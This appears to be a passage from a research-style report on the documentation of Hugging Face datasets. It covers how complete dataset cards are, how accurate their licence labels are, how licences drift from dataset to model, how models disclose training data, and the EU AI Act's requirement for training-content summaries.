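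The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models, including open-source ones, to publish a summary of their training content. Enforcement starts on 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. Jernite had contributed to discussions of an early template by Warso, Gahntz and Keller (2024), and warned in Hugging Face's *EU Training Data Transparency* that using one format for every kind of data could make the most relevant details hard to find. A dataset card can supply part of the summary, such as a public dataset's origin, languages and filtering. For one of its own language models, Hugging Face published the *SmolLM3-3B Public Summary of Training Content* (2025), which links to eight large datasets on the Hub and refers readers to their documentation for details of filtering. But a card cannot show which datasets a developer combined, whether the developer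 also used private or customer data, or which AI models generated extra training text. In its *SmolLM3-3B* assessment, the AI Accountability Lab, a research group in Dublin, scored the summary 96% for transparency about public datasets and 60% for synthetic and other data.

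## Judging a dataset by its card

Lhoest and colleagues propose that users choose a dataset by filtering on tags and then reading the cards. This works only if contributors have added the right tags, written a full card and given the correct licence. Researchers have since checked how often contributors do so.

### What a tag search misses

People can now upload data to the Hub without any tags. Wilson and colleagues found that only about a tenth of datasets have a language label, so a tag search for Spanish question-answering datasets will miss any that are unlabeled. A keyword search may find some of them.

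### How full the cards were in 2022 and 2023

The most detailed counts of what dataset cards contain were made when the Hub was a small fraction of its present size. For *The State of Documentation Practices of Third-party Machine Learning Models and Datasets* (2023), Lang Oreamuno, Khan and colleagues collected the cards of all 6,758 datasets on the Hub on 4 July 2022. Only 1,925 (28.5%) had a card with any text.

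Eight months later, Yang and colleagues found a card file in 14,011 of 24,065 repositories, but 6,578 of these files were empty. That left 7,433 datasets (30.9%) with a written card. The number of written cards had almost quadrupled, barely keeping up with the uploads.

Both teams then left out the empty cards and checked which of the template's five sections had content. Lang Oreamuno and colleagues drew a random sample of 321 cards, and two team members judged by hand whether the text under each heading followed the template. Yang and colleagues used a program to search all 7,433 cards for the template's exact headings.

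| Section of the card | 321 cards read by hand, July 2022 | 7,433 cards read by program, March 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset description | 68% | 46% |
| Dataset structure | 67% | 34% |
| Dataset creation | 17% | 15% |
| Considerations for using the data | 9% | 8% |
| Additional information | 46% | 58% |

The two methods give similar results for the sections that people rarely filled in. The larger gaps in the first two rows could come from newer uploads or from the program, which missed anything under an unusual heading. About 16% of the headings in the cards matched none of the suggested titles.

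These percentages leave out every dataset without a written card. Eight percent of 7,433 is about 600, so in March 2023 only about one dataset in 40 on the whole Hub had anything in the section on biases, limitations and social impact.

In the hand-read sample, Lang Oreamuno and colleagues found licensing information in 41% of the cards, the source of the data in 18%, and information about the annotators in 12%. Yang and colleagues had five doctoral students score the quality of 150 random cards from 0 to 5. The average was 2.92 for describing the dataset, 1.21 for explaining how its makers had processed the data, and 1.14 for guidance on using it.

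More recent evidence covers less. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur et al., 2026) started from the models on the Hub in August 2025 and traced 3,338 datasets that developers had used to train models and, through those models, to build applications. It found no README, the file that holds the card, for 1,158 of them (34.7%). Because all 3,338 had known users, the average upload is probably less likely to have a README. The paper did not measure how complete the other READMEs were, and the 2026 *CroissantMiner* figures are for papers rather than cards.

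### Popular datasets and their cards

Popular datasets had much better cards. Among datasets with a written card, Yang and colleagues found all five sections filled in for 86.0% of the 100 most downloaded, but for only 7.9% of those that nobody had downloaded. Even in the top 100, the section on considerations for use took up just 2.1% of the text, compared with 36.2% for the description and 33.6% for the structure. (The paper's discussion repeats the 2% as the share of cards that have this section, which is a slip. The share of cards is the 8% in the table.)

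The 86.0% may also overstate how informative these cards were. Yang and colleagues report that 29% of all cards followed the recommended structure, which they define as having all five sections filled in. But if only 8% had the considerations section, at most 8% could have had all five, so the two counts must have used different tests for a filled section. The template's placeholder, "More Information Needed", may explain the difference, since a program could easily count it as content.

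Rondina, Vetrò and De Martin (2025), in *Completeness of Datasets Documentation on ML/AI repositories*, used a stricter test. Despite its date, the work first appeared in 2023, and the team collected the data when the Hub was about a tenth of its size that year. They took the 25 most popular datasets from each of four websites and went through the download pages with a list of yes-or-no questions. For the 25 on Hugging Face, they found:

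- the recommended splits for 92%
- the licence and terms of use for 48%
- possible biases or offensive content for 12%
- confidentiality for 8%
- uses to avoid for 8%
- the period of data collection for 4%
- how the owners manage older versions for none

Hugging Face still had the highest average of the four sites, and its card for CNN/DailyMail, a set of news articles, was the most complete of all 100. But two of the other sites, OpenML and the UCI repository, listed a licence for every dataset. Rondina and colleagues attribute such differences to the sites' forms, since people tend to supply the information a site has a field for.

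Datasets with a written card accounted for 95.0% of all downloads in March 2023, but the cards did not necessarily attract users. The best-known benchmarks were in the 2021 catalogue, where adding a dataset included filling in a card. A large laboratory can both document a dataset and promote it, and people are more willing to improve the card of a dataset they already use.

Yang and colleagues tried to rule out some of these explanations by comparing datasets from the same month and field. They also counted downloads of the models trained on each dataset. The higher-ranked datasets still had longer cards. This comparison controls for age and subject, but not for fame or money.

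Yang and colleagues also trained a language model to predict a dataset's download rank, on a scale from 0 to 1, from the text of its card. When they deleted the instructions for use from 567 cards that had them, the average prediction fell from 0.3917 to 0.3732. Their paper describes this as a 1.85% decrease in downloads, but only the predictions changed. The experiment shows only that the model had learned to associate such instructions with popular datasets. To test the effect on actual downloads, they suggest a randomised trial in which researchers would add instructions to some cards and not to others.

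### Whether the licence label is right

A wrong licence can do more damage than a missing one, because users may act on it. In *The Data Provenance Initiative*, Mahari, Chen and colleagues (2023) audited 1,858 datasets from 44 popular collections for fine-tuning, which means adapting a trained language model to follow instructions or do particular tasks. With help from legal experts, they looked for the licence the creators had given the data itself and compared it with the label on three websites. In their summary, more than 70% of licences were missing and more than 50% were wrong.

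The table below shows the auditors' detailed results for Hugging Face, with one row for each type of label on the site.

| Label on Hugging Face | Datasets | Commercial use allowed | No licence found | Non-commercial only | Academic only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial use allowed | 462 | 176 | 164 | 113 | 9 |
| No label | 1,289 | 677 | 395 | 152 | 65 |
| Non-commercial only | 89 | 1 | 6 | 80 | 2 |
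| Academic only | 18 | 2 | 5 | 7 | 4 |

Hugging Face had no licence label for 69% of the datasets. The auditors agreed with 260 of the 569 labels it did have, or 46%. The first row matters most to a company. Of the 462 datasets labelled as allowing commercial use, the auditors could confirm only 176. The creators of another 122 had ruled out commercial use, and the auditors found no licence for the data in the remaining 164.

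Mahari and colleagues think licence labels are usually wrong because contributors copy the licence of the accompanying code, which may not apply to the data. Their figure of 27% for overly permissive labels needs some care, because it includes 217 datasets that had no label but whose creators had set restrictions.

Some of the auditors' classifications are debatable. They counted OpenAI's terms of use, which forbid using its models' output to build competing models, as a non-commercial licence, though they acknowledge that these terms may not bind someone who did not generate the text. They also chose well-known collections rather than a random sample, and a few collections contain hundreds of datasets each, so the error rate for the Hub as a whole could be quite different.

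### When the label is all there is

Even a correct licence label may leave out what a user needs to comply with the licence. The permissive licences MIT, Apache 2.0 and BSD let people use, change and redistribute a work for any purpose, provided they pass on the licence text and any copyright notice. Jewitt and colleagues looked for both in the files of 1,015 datasets with one of these labels. They found the full licence text in 36 (3.5%), a copyright notice in 30 (3.0%), and both in 23 (2.3%). Among applications on GitHub, 74.2% had both.

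Some well-known publishers left out licence information. Anthropic's hh-rlhf, a popular set of human judgements of chatbot answers, had an MIT label but no licence text. OpenAssistant's oasst1, a set of conversations, had the text but named no copyright holder. The team's quick search probably missed few licence files. When they scanned every file in 345 dataset repositories, they found only five where the quick search had overlooked all the licence information.

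Jewitt and colleagues, who say they are not lawyers, argue that without these files, reuse may fall outside the licence and leave the user without permission. An owner who chooses the MIT label presumably wants people to reuse the data, and anyone can look up the standard text. The copyright holder's name is harder to find, particularly if the uploader did not create the dataset. The audit leaves out Creative Commons licences, which are common for datasets and have different rules.

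The two sites probably differ because GitHub users conventionally put a licence file at the top of a project, while Hugging Face has people choose a licence in the card's metadata. The label makes datasets easy to filter, but it gives only the licence's name.

### Licences that change along the way

A dataset's licence can also disappear as other people build on the data. In *Don't Trust the Label*, Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2026) followed 232,270 chains, each consisting of a dataset, a model trained on it and an application that uses the model. In 62.3% of the chains, at least one of the three had no declared licence. A popular dataset appears in thousands of chains, so this figure is not the share of datasets without a licence. ImageNet-1K, a standard collection of labelled images, has no declared licence on the Hub, but 208 of the 243 models trained on it have one.

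In the 87,639 chains where all three had a licence, the terms often changed. Share-alike licences require anyone who adapts a work to release the result under the same terms. Of the 15,678 chains that began with a share-alike dataset, only 739 (4.7%) ended with a share-alike licence, while 95.1% of those that began with a permissive licence ended with one. Most of the changes happened between the dataset and the model, so someone who checks only the model's licence will miss them.

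A changed licence label may not be a breach, because courts are still deciding how copyright applies to training, and a model may not count as an adaptation of its data. The researchers also treated vague labels such as "other" as meaning no licence, although some may refer to a custom licence.

The risk is clearer when the first label is false. Books3, a collection of 196,640 books from a pirate library, circulated under an MIT label without the authors' or publishers' permission. A Danish rights group had it taken down in 2023. In a lawsuit by authors against Anthropic, a US court held that training on books was fair use but that obtaining and keeping pirated copies was not. Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion, and the court approved the settlement in July 2026.

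### The list of models trained on a dataset

The list of models on a dataset's page could help a user judge the dataset by its results, but it depends on model makers naming their training data. In *Don't Trust the Label*, Jewitt and colleagues report that 7.1% of models on the Hub do so. The figure comes from the team's February audit, which counted 136,890 models with a dataset tag among the 1,922,385 on the Hub on 8 August 2025. They also cite other researchers' earlier estimate of about 14%.

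Dataset information is more common for models that people use. In *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face*, Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026) used an automatic tool to examine the 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads and found dataset information for 38,542, or 39.35%. Most models on the Hub have few downloads, which helps explain why the share is so much lower when every model counts equally.

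Disclosure of training data has become less common among the most popular models. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki et al., 2025), which Jernite co-wrote, measured the share of downloads that went to models whose makers had named their training data and made it available. Annotators checked 2,875 models, taken from the 200 most downloaded each week since June 2020.

| Period | Training data named and available | Training data not disclosed |
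|---|---|---|
| Up to 2022 | 79.3% | 9.8% |
| 2023 | 58.5% | 23.4% |
| 2024 | 53.5% | 31.6% |
| 2025, to August | 39.8% | 43.1% |

The 39.8% is close to the figure from Erfan and colleagues only by coincidence, since one is a share of downloads and the other a share of models. The fall partly reflects a change in what people download. Before 2023 they mostly downloaded small models for classifying or comparing text, and the makers of these models usually named their data. By 2025 large generative models made up a much bigger share of downloads.

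Names can also be too vague to create a link. Jewitt and colleagues collected 12,514 different dataset names from model pages and could match only 10,193 to a dataset on the Hub. A short list of models is therefore weak evidence that few people have used a dataset. A researcher who wants to test models on a dataset also cannot assume that a model missing from the list was not trained on it.

### What to check outside the card

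*TEDI*, a 2025 set of indicators for comparing dataset documentation, includes questions about upstream licences, the removal of records and independent audits. *TEDI* (2025) is a useful guide to what a card ought to cover. Where the card has no answer, a careful user can look elsewhere:

- **The rows.** Read a random sample from every split, looking for the wrong language, duplicates, names, addresses and abusive text.
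- **The original source.** Find the creators' paper or website, and check that the licence there applies to the data and not only to the code.
- **The upstream data.** List the datasets and websites that the data came from, and check the terms of each one.
- **Removals and corrections.** Look through the discussion page and the version history for withdrawn records, known errors and complaints.
- **Other people's results.** Search for papers that use or criticise the dataset, as the list of models will be incomplete.
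- **A record of the terms.** Save the licence text, any copyright notice and the card along with the exact revision, in case the owner later changes or deletes them.
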